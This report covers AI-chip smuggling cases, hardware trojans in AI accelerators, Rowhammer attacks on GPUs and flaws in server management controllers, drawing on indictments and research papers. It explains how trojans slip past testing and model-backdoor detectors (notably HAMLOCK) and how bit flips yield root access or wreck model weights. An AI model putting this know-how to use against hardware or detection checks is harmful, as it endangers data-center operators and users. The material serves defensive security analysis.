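Diversion starts with an order that looks genuine. The most detailed public account of how it works is a federal indictment unsealed in Manhattan on March 19, 2026. It charges three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a large California server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the rest of the account remains an allegation.

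In the scheme alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Super Micro's compliance staff received false records that listed Company-1 as the final user.

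A pass-through company like this solves the smuggler's hardest problem, getting the manufacturer to sell. It places large orders, pays for them and has an address in a country where the sale is legal. The manufacturer's sales staff also have good reason to want the business. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the aim was to increase sales and revenue. The Wire China calculates in *Inside Job* (2026) that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company.

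Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in those two years. The Justice Department specifically says that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors evidently believe that much of the rest went there too, but they give no figure for it. Many news reports nevertheless describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

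Company-1 was supposed to own the servers, so it had to be able to show them. According to prosecutors, the defendants put thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in the warehouses where the real ones should have been. Super Micro's own auditors visited in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were later set out for an inspector from the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the Commerce Department inspection to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

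The dummies exploited the fact that counting boxes and reading stickers doesn't show whether the machines are real. Turning on a few machines at random would have exposed the replicas immediately, but it takes longer and requires power and some expertise. Some American lawmakers want advanced chips to have location tracking so that the government doesn't have to rely on warehouse visits.

Sun and Liaw pleaded not guilty, but on October 8, 2026, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he did so under a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw still denies the charges. Chang has not appeared in court, and the Justice Department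 called him a fugitive in March.

Liaw's trial was due to begin on November 2, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. It has reportedly moved to March 2027, but the only source is Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, which circulated as a repost on an internet forum. Patel says the delay followed the disclosure that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not settle whether Liaw took part.

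Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* reports that the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through the United Arab Emirates, a method similar to the one alleged now but with a different intermediary.

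### Other routes

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved smaller sums and less elaborate methods. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said members of the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods falsely in shipping papers.

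In that case the smugglers had to hide what the goods were as they left the United States. In the Super Micro case the servers could leave openly and correctly labeled, because the lie was about who would use them. The second method can move far more hardware, but it needs a believable customer and, ideally, help inside the manufacturer. It also leaves investigators a long trail of orders, payments and audits.

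In a similar case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly forging documents to cover up illegal exports to China. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* identifies the chips as B300s. Constantin mentions another American case from early October, in which prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

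The large number of cases in one year probably reflects both more smuggling and closer government scrutiny. Prosecutions are a poor measure of total smuggling because they leave out anyone who has not been caught.

### How many accelerators is that?

Dollar figures are hard to judge without converting them into numbers of chips. Dividing a figure by $26,000, Epoch AI's price for an H100, gives a high count because that price excludes the rest of the server. A low count comes from dividing by about $69,000, the price per chip when a complete rack of 72 newer chips costs about $5 million.

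| Value of hardware | H100s at $26,000 each | Newer accelerators, in $5 million racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one trailer) | 38 | 14 |
| $160 million (Operation Gatekeeper) | 6,200 | 2,300 |
| $510 million (alleged diversion, spring 2025) | 19,600 | 7,300 |
| $2.5 billion (all of Company-1's purchases) | 96,200 | 36,000 |

The first row is hypothetical because the million-dollar trailer near Chicago held power equipment. The Indian Express reports that the Super Micro indictment names the H100, the H200 and the newer B200 as the restricted chips, and that they came in complete servers. The actual number of chips in the $510 million of diverted hardware is therefore probably between the figures in the two columns. Land Line quotes a lower rack price of $3 million. If such a rack also holds 72 accelerators, the diverted hardware would contain about 12,000.

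In November 2026 the Abilene site had compute equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s. A trailer load of H100s worth $1 million would be about 1/27,000 of that. Even on the high count, the $510 million of hardware diverted over three weeks would be just under 2 percent, and everything Company-1 bought would be less than 10 percent. But frontier clusters were much smaller when the diversion took place. In the early 2026 data, the Abilene site had the equivalent of 255,000 H100s, so that diversion would have equaled nearly 8 percent of it.

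One trailer holds too few AI chips to train a leading model, but a few dozen chips could run a capable, already trained model for a small group. Several thousand are enough for serious research and for training a good model, though not one of the largest.

### How many chips have reached China?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred this from public evidence of smuggling, allowing for unreported cases.

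If the Super Micro allegations are true, one network moved roughly 7,000 to 20,000 accelerators in three weeks of 2025, close to the lowest estimate for all smugglers in the whole of 2024. The two years may have been different, but a total of 10,000 now looks much too low for 2025. The case is weaker evidence about the top of the range, because it may have been the largest operation of its kind.

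If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would be equivalent to about a seventh of the Abilene site as it stood in November 2026. They could matter a good deal to a few Chinese companies, especially if those companies got most of them, but they would not let China overtake the United States in compute.

The Trump administration has since reduced the incentive to smuggle H200s by approving licenses for Nvidia to sell them to China. Tom's Hardware reported that by March 2026 the first preliminary orders were coming in. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has little reason to pay a smuggler's markup for one that comes without the manufacturer's support. Customs officers can't tell from the chip alone whether an H200 export is legal, because that now depends on whether the seller has a license.

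Even with license approvals for the H200, Nvidia had to persuade the Chinese authorities to accept the chips, so a company that Beijing discourages from buying American chips may still turn to the black market. The approvals also did not cover Nvidia's most advanced designs, so smugglers will probably concentrate on those. The Taiwanese case over B300s is consistent with this.

Prices also suggest that demand remains strong. Rogelberg cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that the black-market price in China of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip, had more than doubled since the start of the year. This is one product, and the worldwide memory shortage may explain part of the increase. Still, the price would probably have fallen if licensed H200s had satisfied Chinese buyers.

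### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs more than chips to get working compute. Many data-center accelerators fit only on boards made for particular servers, so a thief with loose chips needs the matching machines. Complete racks also need liquid cooling and a great deal of power. Combining several servers into a cluster takes fast switches, optical cables and people who can set them up. Gangs do steal networking gear, as the April theft shows, but gear from one stolen trailer is unlikely to match gear from another.

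Diversion avoids most of this, since the buyer can order complete servers with compatible equipment, but Nvidia says it provides no service for diverted systems. According to Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Nvidia argues that such shipments are often short-lived because the servers receive no official support or software updates. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, since it makes smuggling seem less of a problem. A server can run without a warranty, and a large company can employ its own engineers and keep spare machines for parts, though a small group with one stolen server would have more trouble.

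Reselling AI machines is a problem mainly for thieves. Tom's Hardware points out that buyers can check serial numbers with the manufacturer and will probably demand receipts and warranties. Consumer graphics cards are much easier to sell because they work in an ordinary PC. Thieves took a truckload of them in 2021, and a major retailer in Vietnam was selling them at a discount a few months later.

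Buyers barred from the legal market may not ask for proof of purchase. Investigators told NBC that thieves may have overseas buyers lined up before they take a shipment. If so, serial numbers and warranties protect honest buyers but do little to deter theft.

The victim also loses more than the thief gains. Insurance may cover the price of the hardware, but it doesn't supply replacements when chips are scarce. Verisk told Fortune that the disruption can cost a company several times the value of what was stolen. A data center missing its switches or power equipment can't use accelerators that arrived safely.

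## Could chips and servers be tampered with before they are installed?

Chips and servers could be tampered with before they are installed. A US intelligence agency has altered network equipment on its way to customers, and researchers have hidden malicious circuits in small AI accelerators. No one has publicly shown a data-center accelerator that was tampered with before delivery, but this is weak reassurance because a buyer who looked for a hidden circuit in a modern chip would probably miss it.

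### From design to delivery

A company that designs a chip usually writes only part of the design itself. It buys ready-made blocks from outside vendors and uses other firms' software to convert the whole design into a map of gates, the tiny circuits that each perform one logical operation. An employee, a vendor or someone who controls the software can add almost any circuit at this stage. The addition has a good chance of going undetected, because everyone later in the chain assumes the finished design is correct and checks the chip against it.

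The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory such as TSMC's that makes chips for other companies. Someone who intercepts the files, breaks into the foundry's storage or works there could swap a few gates for others, and the foundry would then make the altered chip as usual. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), one person with access to the files is enough. A foundry whose management took part could do much more, including changing the chemical treatment of single transistors in ways that leave the layout looking normal. But it would be risking its whole business, and a customer with the original design could at least compare the chip with it.

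Workers and subcontractors at board and server factories can add a component or load altered firmware, which takes far less skill than changing a chip. An extra component is visible to anyone who compares the board with its drawings, though few buyers of thousands of servers do so. Altered firmware leaves no physical trace. The owner can detect it by comparing it with the manufacturer's copy, but this fails if the altered firmware returns a false copy of itself.

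Freight workers, resellers and intelligence services can open a finished server in transit. They have hours or days, which is enough time to change firmware or install a small device but not to redesign a processor. Only the servers they open are affected, so spot checks are likely to miss the tampering. If an attacker alters 10 servers out of 1,000 and the buyer takes apart 20 chosen at random, the chance of missing all 10 is about 82 percent.

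### How a hardware trojan works

A hardware trojan has two parts. The trigger is a circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular number or the millionth calculation. The payload is a circuit that then does the damage, such as shutting down the chip or leaking information. The US Defense Department first discussed such trojans publicly in 2005, according to Puschner, Moos and colleagues in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*.

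Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 quintillion such numbers, and a tester that tried a billion every second would need 585 years to try them all. Manufacturers instead test for defects, such as a wire stuck at one value. Many chips also have a built-in self-test that compresses the results into a short signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes how an attacker can design a trojan so that the altered circuit produces the same signature as a sound one.

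Attackers would struggle to change a model's answers by tampering with the design of an AI accelerator. The model usually doesn't exist yet when engineers design the chip, so the attacker can't know which numbers to alter. A kill switch doesn't require that knowledge because it works whatever the chip is running.

### Experiments on AI accelerators

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *Evil from Within* by building a trojan that does nothing until someone loads instructions into it. They added it to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and ran the modified design on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits its owner can reconfigure after manufacture.

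The trojan sits where the accelerator reads a model's parameters, or weights, from memory. It compares the address of each incoming batch of weights with a stored list. If an address matches, the trojan replaces those weights with its own values just before the calculation. The copy of the model outside the accelerator never changes, so it still passes a cryptographic check.

The researchers tested the trojan on a model that recognizes traffic signs. It was meant to make the model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a pattern covered 6.25 percent of the picture. With 30 altered parameters this worked 78.15 percent of the time, and further changes raised the rate to only about 83 percent. On ordinary pictures the model was right about 94 percent of the time, the same as without the trojan. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down.

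The attacker needs access to the design or factory and later to the installed device. Warnecke and colleagues think a state or a multinational corporation could manage both. They took a shortcut by loading the altered parameters through the FPGA's normal reconfiguration. An attacker using a chip that can't be reconfigured would need a hidden way to deliver them, and the extra circuitry would give inspectors one more thing to find. The researchers argue that the attack would also work on chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture, but they did not test this.

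In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split the attack between the model and the chip. They altered one to three of the model's neurons, the units that pass numbers from layer to layer, to give unusually high values when a picture contained a 3-by-3-pixel square. A trojan in the chip detects these high values and raises the score of the attacker's wrong answer. On clean hardware, the altered model gave that answer at most 0.6 percent of the time. With the trojan, it did so 100 percent of the time in the one-neuron version and 93 to 100 percent of the time in the three-neuron version.

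Because the model misbehaves only on the altered chip, two standard tools for finding backdoored models detected none of them. The claim that the hardware is "undetectable" has weaker support. Amgain and colleagues never manufactured the circuit, but estimated its size and power with design software for an old 45-nanometer process. It added at most 0.1 percent to the area but, in one design, 3.4 percent to the power. They ran no hardware detection tests, arguing that such tests would be impractical. They also excluded commercial GPUs and concentrated on custom chips for small devices, whose manufacturer may receive the customer's model and can then alter both the chip and the model. A data-center operator normally loads its own model, so the attacker would have to gain access to the model separately.

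*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attack through design software. The researchers modified FINN, an open-source program that turns a trained model into a circuit for an FPGA, so that it added a counter and a few lines of malicious logic to the model's last layer. They ran the result on a small PYNQ-Z1 board. In the most damaging version, the accelerator works normally for four pictures and then gives the same answer for every later one. Accuracy fell from 92.96 to 10.12 percent on handwritten digits and from 84.19 to 10.00 percent on small photographs. Both tests have ten categories, so guessing would score about 10 percent.

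FINN's own check missed the trojan because it resets the circuit after one input, so the counter never reached five. Feeding in a handful of pictures without a reset would have exposed this version. But an attacker could make the trojan trigger at a count of a million instead, and a tester wouldn't know how many inputs to run to reach it.

None of the three experiments used a commercial data-center accelerator. *Evil from Within* came closest, with a commercial design on a reconfigurable chip. Researchers outside Nvidia can't modify the company's closed designs or have them manufactured, so the lack of such an experiment is weak evidence about what an insider could do. Nvidia's H100 is also far more complex than the test circuits, and operators split large models across many accelerators, which would make it harder to alter a particular answer.

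The experiments also concentrate on making image classifiers give wrong answers. A state that wanted to hurt a rival's AI project would more likely want a kill switch, a way to leak the model, or occasional errors that ruin training. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists model corruption and information theft among the possible uses of trojans in GPUs and TPUs, but it relies on earlier research and describes no actual case.

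### Checking the design

Engineers can look for trojans before a chip goes to the foundry, when removing one is still cheap. They can simulate the design, but this exposes a trojan only if the simulation happens to trigger it. They can also try to prove mathematically that the design does only what it should, but this requires a complete description of everything the chip is allowed to do, which nobody has for a large chip.

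Another method is to look for gates with unusual connections, since a trojan tends to link parts of a circuit that would not normally be connected. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, trained a program to rank gates this way without a clean design for comparison. Inspectors who examined the top-ranked 10 percent would find 60 percent of the trojan gates on average, though the rate ranged from 10 percent for one circuit to 100 percent for another. Finding only some of the gates can still be useful, because one may be enough to expose the whole trojan.

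Inspectors would still have many nodes to check. The largest test design had 9.87 million nodes, roughly equivalent to gates, of which 171 belonged to trojans. The top 10 percent, or 987,000 nodes, included about 154 of those 171, which is one in 6,400. Popryho and colleagues say industrial designs have hundreds of millions to several billion gates. They or other researchers had also planted the trojans used in the tests, and someone who knew the method could try to design a less conspicuous one.

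An inspector who finds something suspicious still has to decide whether it is malicious. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of one block of an open-source accelerator design published by Nvidia. The block forwarded 30 of 31 requests to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The remaining request went to an unused address. The missing check may be harmless, because the rest of the chip can do the checking, and nothing suggests that anyone left it out on purpose. But the design would look the same if an outside vendor had done so deliberately.

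### Measuring and photographing the finished chip

A trojan draws a little power and may slightly alter a chip's timing or electromagnetic emissions. Engineers can compare these signals, called side channels, with those of a chip known to be clean. The comparison leaves the chip intact, so in principle they could test every one.

Side channels can miss a small trojan because no two chips are identical, and its effects are hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between them. According to the 2015 paper on self-tests, side channels typically reveal only trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. Nvidia says the H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if the same proportions hold, a trojan of several million transistors could escape detection. Instruments have improved since 2015, but chips have also grown. The trojan in *Evil from Within* takes up 0.24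 percent of a small accelerator and is probably large enough to find this way, but the same circuit in an H100 would be far too small.

The method also needs a trusted sample, which may not exist, because a trojan in the original design would be in every chip. An owner could instead run the same model in software and compare its outputs with the chip's, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest. The outputs would differ only if the test inputs happened to include the trigger.

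The most direct way to check a chip for tampering is to photograph its circuits. Technicians remove the chip's layers, take pictures with an electron microscope and compare them with the design. Puschner and colleagues (2022) tried this on four real chips from successively finer manufacturing generations, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. One team altered some of the design data so that it no longer matched the finished chips, and another team looked for the differences.

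The searchers found every change in the three older generations but missed some in the 28-nanometer chip. Electronics For You reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard groups of transistors from which designers build a circuit. That is few enough to check by hand. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested that machine learning could probably improve the method enough to catch the changes it missed.

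Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures to find out whether the first study had missed changes because the images were blurry or because of the cells themselves. Their improved method caught every missed change. But they found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometer chip that look identical in the pictures even though they do different jobs. Usually this is because one cell does the opposite of the other. The 40- and 90-nanometer chips had one such pair each. Clearer pictures of the same kind would not help much in telling these cells apart, because their visible features are in the same places.

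Researchers designed an altered version of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in the 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. Any program could then read passwords or encryption keys. The researchers simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it. The alteration has no trigger and is always active, so a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it at once. A version with a trigger would require many more swaps.

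Designers of sensitive chips could remedy this weakness cheaply by avoiding the lookalike cells. More expensive microscopy that reveals the chemical treatment of the transistors might also distinguish them. No one has tried either approach on a current accelerator, whose features are much finer than those of a 28-nanometer chip. Lookalikes may not become more common as chip features shrink, since the 40-nanometer chip had fewer close matches than the 65-nanometer one.

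Photographing a chip usually destroys it, so the buyer can't use the one they have checked. A foundry normally prints the same pattern on every chip in a production run, so one sample can represent the rest when checking for tampering there. But a sample can easily miss tampering if an attacker has altered only a few units. Comparing the photographs with the design also won't reveal a trojan that was already in the design.

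### Interception and the Supermicro dispute

The best evidence of tampering before installation is an internal document of the US National Security Agency (NSA) from June 2010. Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014 in *No Place to Hide*, his book about the files that the former contractor Edward Snowden took from the agency. The document describes how NSA staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants at a secret location, repackaged the devices and sent them on. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. In one case, an implant contacted the agency after several months and gave it access to the target's network.

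This is strong evidence because it is the NSA's own account of its methods. John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, complained to President Obama, and there is no sign that the company had helped the agency. A separate catalog of NSA tools, which *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013, listed implants for the firmware of Dell and HP servers.

The documents describe operations against chosen targets, not whole production runs, and they don't mention AI accelerators. Disabling a cluster this way would require opening a large share of its servers, but spying on it might take only one server with an altered management controller, if the operator's network let the attacker reach other machines from there. Other intelligence services presumably have similar skills, but no leak comparable to Snowden's has exposed them.

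There is much less evidence of altered chips. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such tampering has not been widely observed in AI accelerators. They cite a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA as a precedent, but the researchers who discovered it attributed it to the chip's manufacturer, not to an intruder in the supply chain. China has questioned whether Nvidia's H20 contains a backdoor, which Nvidia denies.

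The most famous accusation of tampering came in October 2018, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. Citing unnamed sources, the article claimed that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips supposedly let attackers in through the management controller, and the operation had reportedly affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro's co-founder now faces smuggling charges, but they concern where servers were sent, not tampering.

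Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro later announced that an outside investigation firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in 2021 published a second article that made wider claims, which Supermicro also rejected.

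The attack is plausible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that, with about $200 of equipment, he could hide a $2 chip on the board of a Cisco firewall and use it to gain control. But Bloomberg's account is doubtful, mainly because nobody has produced an altered board, and someone should have been able to by now if such boards had reached almost 30 companies. The denials are weaker evidence, since a company can be mistaken or have reasons to keep quiet.

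## Could an attacker corrupt or take over hardware that is already running?

An attacker can take over some AI hardware while it is running, without touching it. Researchers have done this to workstation GPUs by flipping bits in their memory. Intruders have exploited a flaw in servers' management controllers, and Chinese state hackers have spent years inside the networks of American utilities. But no one has publicly shown the memory attack working on the largest accelerators, and there is no known case of hackers wrecking an AI data center through its controllers or cooling.

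### Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and opening one row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The program never writes to the neighboring row, so rules limiting where each program may write don't prevent this.

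Attacks on the memory of ordinary processors are more than a decade old. Memory makers responded with a defense that tracks heavily used rows and gives their neighbors an extra refresh. This defense can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also open many decoy rows to overwhelm it.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. They tested four banks (sections of a memory chip) and found eight bits they could flip. The most sensitive bit flipped after their program opened a nearby row about 12,300 times.

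Flipping a single bit could ruin a model. The models in the test stored each weight as a 16-bit number, and changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates everything the model calculates from it. The accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, fell from 80.26 to 0.08 percent. Two of the four bits the researchers tried had this effect, while the other two changed only the less important digits of a weight and did almost no harm.

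To do this, the attacker has to run a program on the same card as the victim and get the victim's weights stored on a weak cell. The attack also works only if the owner has turned off the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the card can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Turning ECC on slowed AI work by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. The same Toronto research group later found two cloud providers renting out cards of this kind with ECC off by default.

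### Taking over the whole machine

In 2026 three new attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. Flipping a bit in the right entry can give an attacker's program access to the page tables. The program can then rewrite them to read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, describes one of the attacks, and a separate team developed another, called GeForge. Both start from an ordinary user's program. According to press reports quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), either can give the attacker control of the main processor's memory, and so of the whole computer. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25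 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory were not.

ECC stops both attacks on cards that support it. The IOMMU, a part of the computer that limits which main memory a device can reach, keeps them from spreading beyond the GPU. Manufacturers often ship computers with the IOMMU turned off because it can cause compatibility problems. GeForge works only when the IOMMU is off, although Tom's Hardware presents its ability to work that way as a strength.

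The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gets past the IOMMU. The researchers again used an A6000 with ECC off and a program without special privileges. After taking over the GPU's memory, they corrupted data that Nvidia's driver accepts from the GPU without checking it properly. This gave them a root shell, with full administrator control of the computer. They also stole encryption keys and a language model's weights from other programs on the card. They propose that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, which would keep the attack from reaching the main processor but would not prevent the bit flips.

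Nvidia had advised owners to turn on ECC, and it worked against all of these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described a way to flip far more bits. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. The GPU also combined many repeated requests into one, which wasted much of the effort. GPUThor avoids having its requests combined and spends more of its time on the rows next to the target. It flipped about 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

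With so many flips, some land in the same ECC group. The researchers tested four banks on each card with ECC off and found 387 pairs of flips that ECC would have detected but not corrected, and two triples that it would have missed. Most of the pairs and both triples were on one card, the A5000, so individual cards evidently differ a good deal.

The researchers could turn on ECC only on their own A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, they caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until the owner resets it. On a cloud machine that takes 0.3 hours to recover, the card would be out of use for about 5.5 hours a day.

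They also gained root access with ECC on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but the attack took less than two minutes. With the IOMMU off, an attacker can use a double flip if they act within about 10 milliseconds, before the GPU stops the program. With the IOMMU on, the attack needs a triple flip, and the researchers found only one on this card, so turning on both defenses still helps a good deal. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the researchers gained root access this way on all four cards, but they showed it only on the A6000.

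| Attack | Cards and memory | Access needed | Result | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | A program on a card shared with the victim | Ruined a model's accuracy | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 and other GDDR6 cards | An ordinary user's program | Control of the computer | ECC; the IOMMU protects the main processor |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000, GDDR6 | An ordinary user's program | Control of the computer | ECC; the IOMMU protects the main processor |
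| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | An ordinary user's program | Control of the computer, even with the IOMMU on | ECC |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, GDDR6 | An ordinary user's program | Control of the computer with ECC on (A6000 only) | ECC and the IOMMU together, though not a complete fix |

In August, OSG (2026), an American research-computing network, passed on Nvidia's revised advice to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU. A driver update can't fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. The Toronto researchers would like future GPUs to count how often each memory row is opened, or to use stronger error correction.

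### Are the largest accelerators vulnerable?

The accelerators that train leading models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not GDDR6. The GPUThor experiments included only one HBM card, Nvidia's A30, which uses the older HBM2. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of its memory and found no flips. Their earlier GPUHammer experiments also found none on the A100, which uses HBM2e, but the attack was much weaker. According to The Next Web, Nvidia has also seen no flips on HBM2e cards under the new attack. No published test covers the H100 or the newer B300.

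HBM is probably harder to attack, but it isn't immune. In laboratory tests, other researchers controlled HBM2 memory directly and made bits flip by opening a row about 20,000 times, not far above the A6000's 12,300. An attacker who can only run programs on a GPU has less control over the memory than those researchers did. Newer HBM also has error correction inside the memory chips, which repairs single flips and can hide them from anyone testing for the weakness.

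The Next Web mentions a report that the attack could still gain root access on A100 servers. An attacker would first have to flip three bits at once on an A100, which nobody has reported doing. The A100 can contain detectable errors better than a workstation card can, but the ECC on both can miss three flips at once.

The owners of the largest clusters mostly run their own programs on whole machines, so an outsider would have little chance to hammer their memory. Cloud companies that share GPUs among unrelated customers are more exposed. Nvidia offers a way to split a large GPU so that each user gets separate memory channels. This would have stopped GPUHammer from corrupting another user's model, but Lin and colleagues list its effect on GPUBreach as unknown.

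### Management controllers

An attacker who takes over a server's management controller can turn the server off, load a different operating system and replace firmware, all without a bit-flipping attack. Reinstalling the main operating system doesn't remove the intruder from the controller.

A flaw in one controller can affect a whole fleet because operators buy thousands of identical servers and manage them through the same network. Servers from different brands can also share a flaw, because many brands license their controller software from the same company, American Megatrends (AMI). In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed that attackers could remotely bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC software and take full control of a server. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia accelerators. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could install altered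 firmware, make servers restart endlessly or disable their circuit boards.

On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog. CISA lists a flaw there only when it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and this was the first management controller flaw on the list. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until July 16 to deal with it. It did not say who had exploited the flaw, which machines they had entered or what they had done there.

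In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that intruders had hidden in the management controllers of HPE servers. It repeatedly erased the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting that they had succeeded, so an administrator who tried to remove the malware by updating the firmware would think it was gone. There is no evidence that these servers were running AI, but management controllers do the same job in AI servers.

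Checking firmware signatures helps, but the checks can have flaws. In September 2025 the security company Binarly reported two flaws in Supermicro's controllers that allowed someone with administrator access to install altered firmware that passed the manufacturer's signature check. An intruder could use such a flaw to keep access to a server after the owner had closed the original way in.

Erasing the controllers' firmware could cause a long outage without destroying any accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. If 50 technicians had to reprogram each board by hand, at half an hour per server, they would need 125 hours each, or about three working weeks. Many boards have a backup copy of their firmware, which would speed up recovery unless the attacker had erased that too. Operators normally keep these controllers off the public internet,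 so an attacker usually has to get into the company's network first.

### Cooling, power and other operational technology

An attacker who controls the operational technology that runs a data center's valves, pumps and power switches could shut down accelerators without breaking into any server. Accelerators slow down and then turn themselves off when they overheat, so a cooling attack is more likely to interrupt work than to destroy chips. A coolant leak or repeated power surges could do lasting damage.

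An intruder who controlled a data center's cooling valves could presumably cause an outage like the accidental one at an Equinix data center in Singapore on October 14, 2023. During work on the cooling system, a contractor sent an incorrect signal that closed valves in the chilled-water system. The rooms overheated, and two banks, DBS and Citibank, lost services. The government later told parliament that about 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions had failed.

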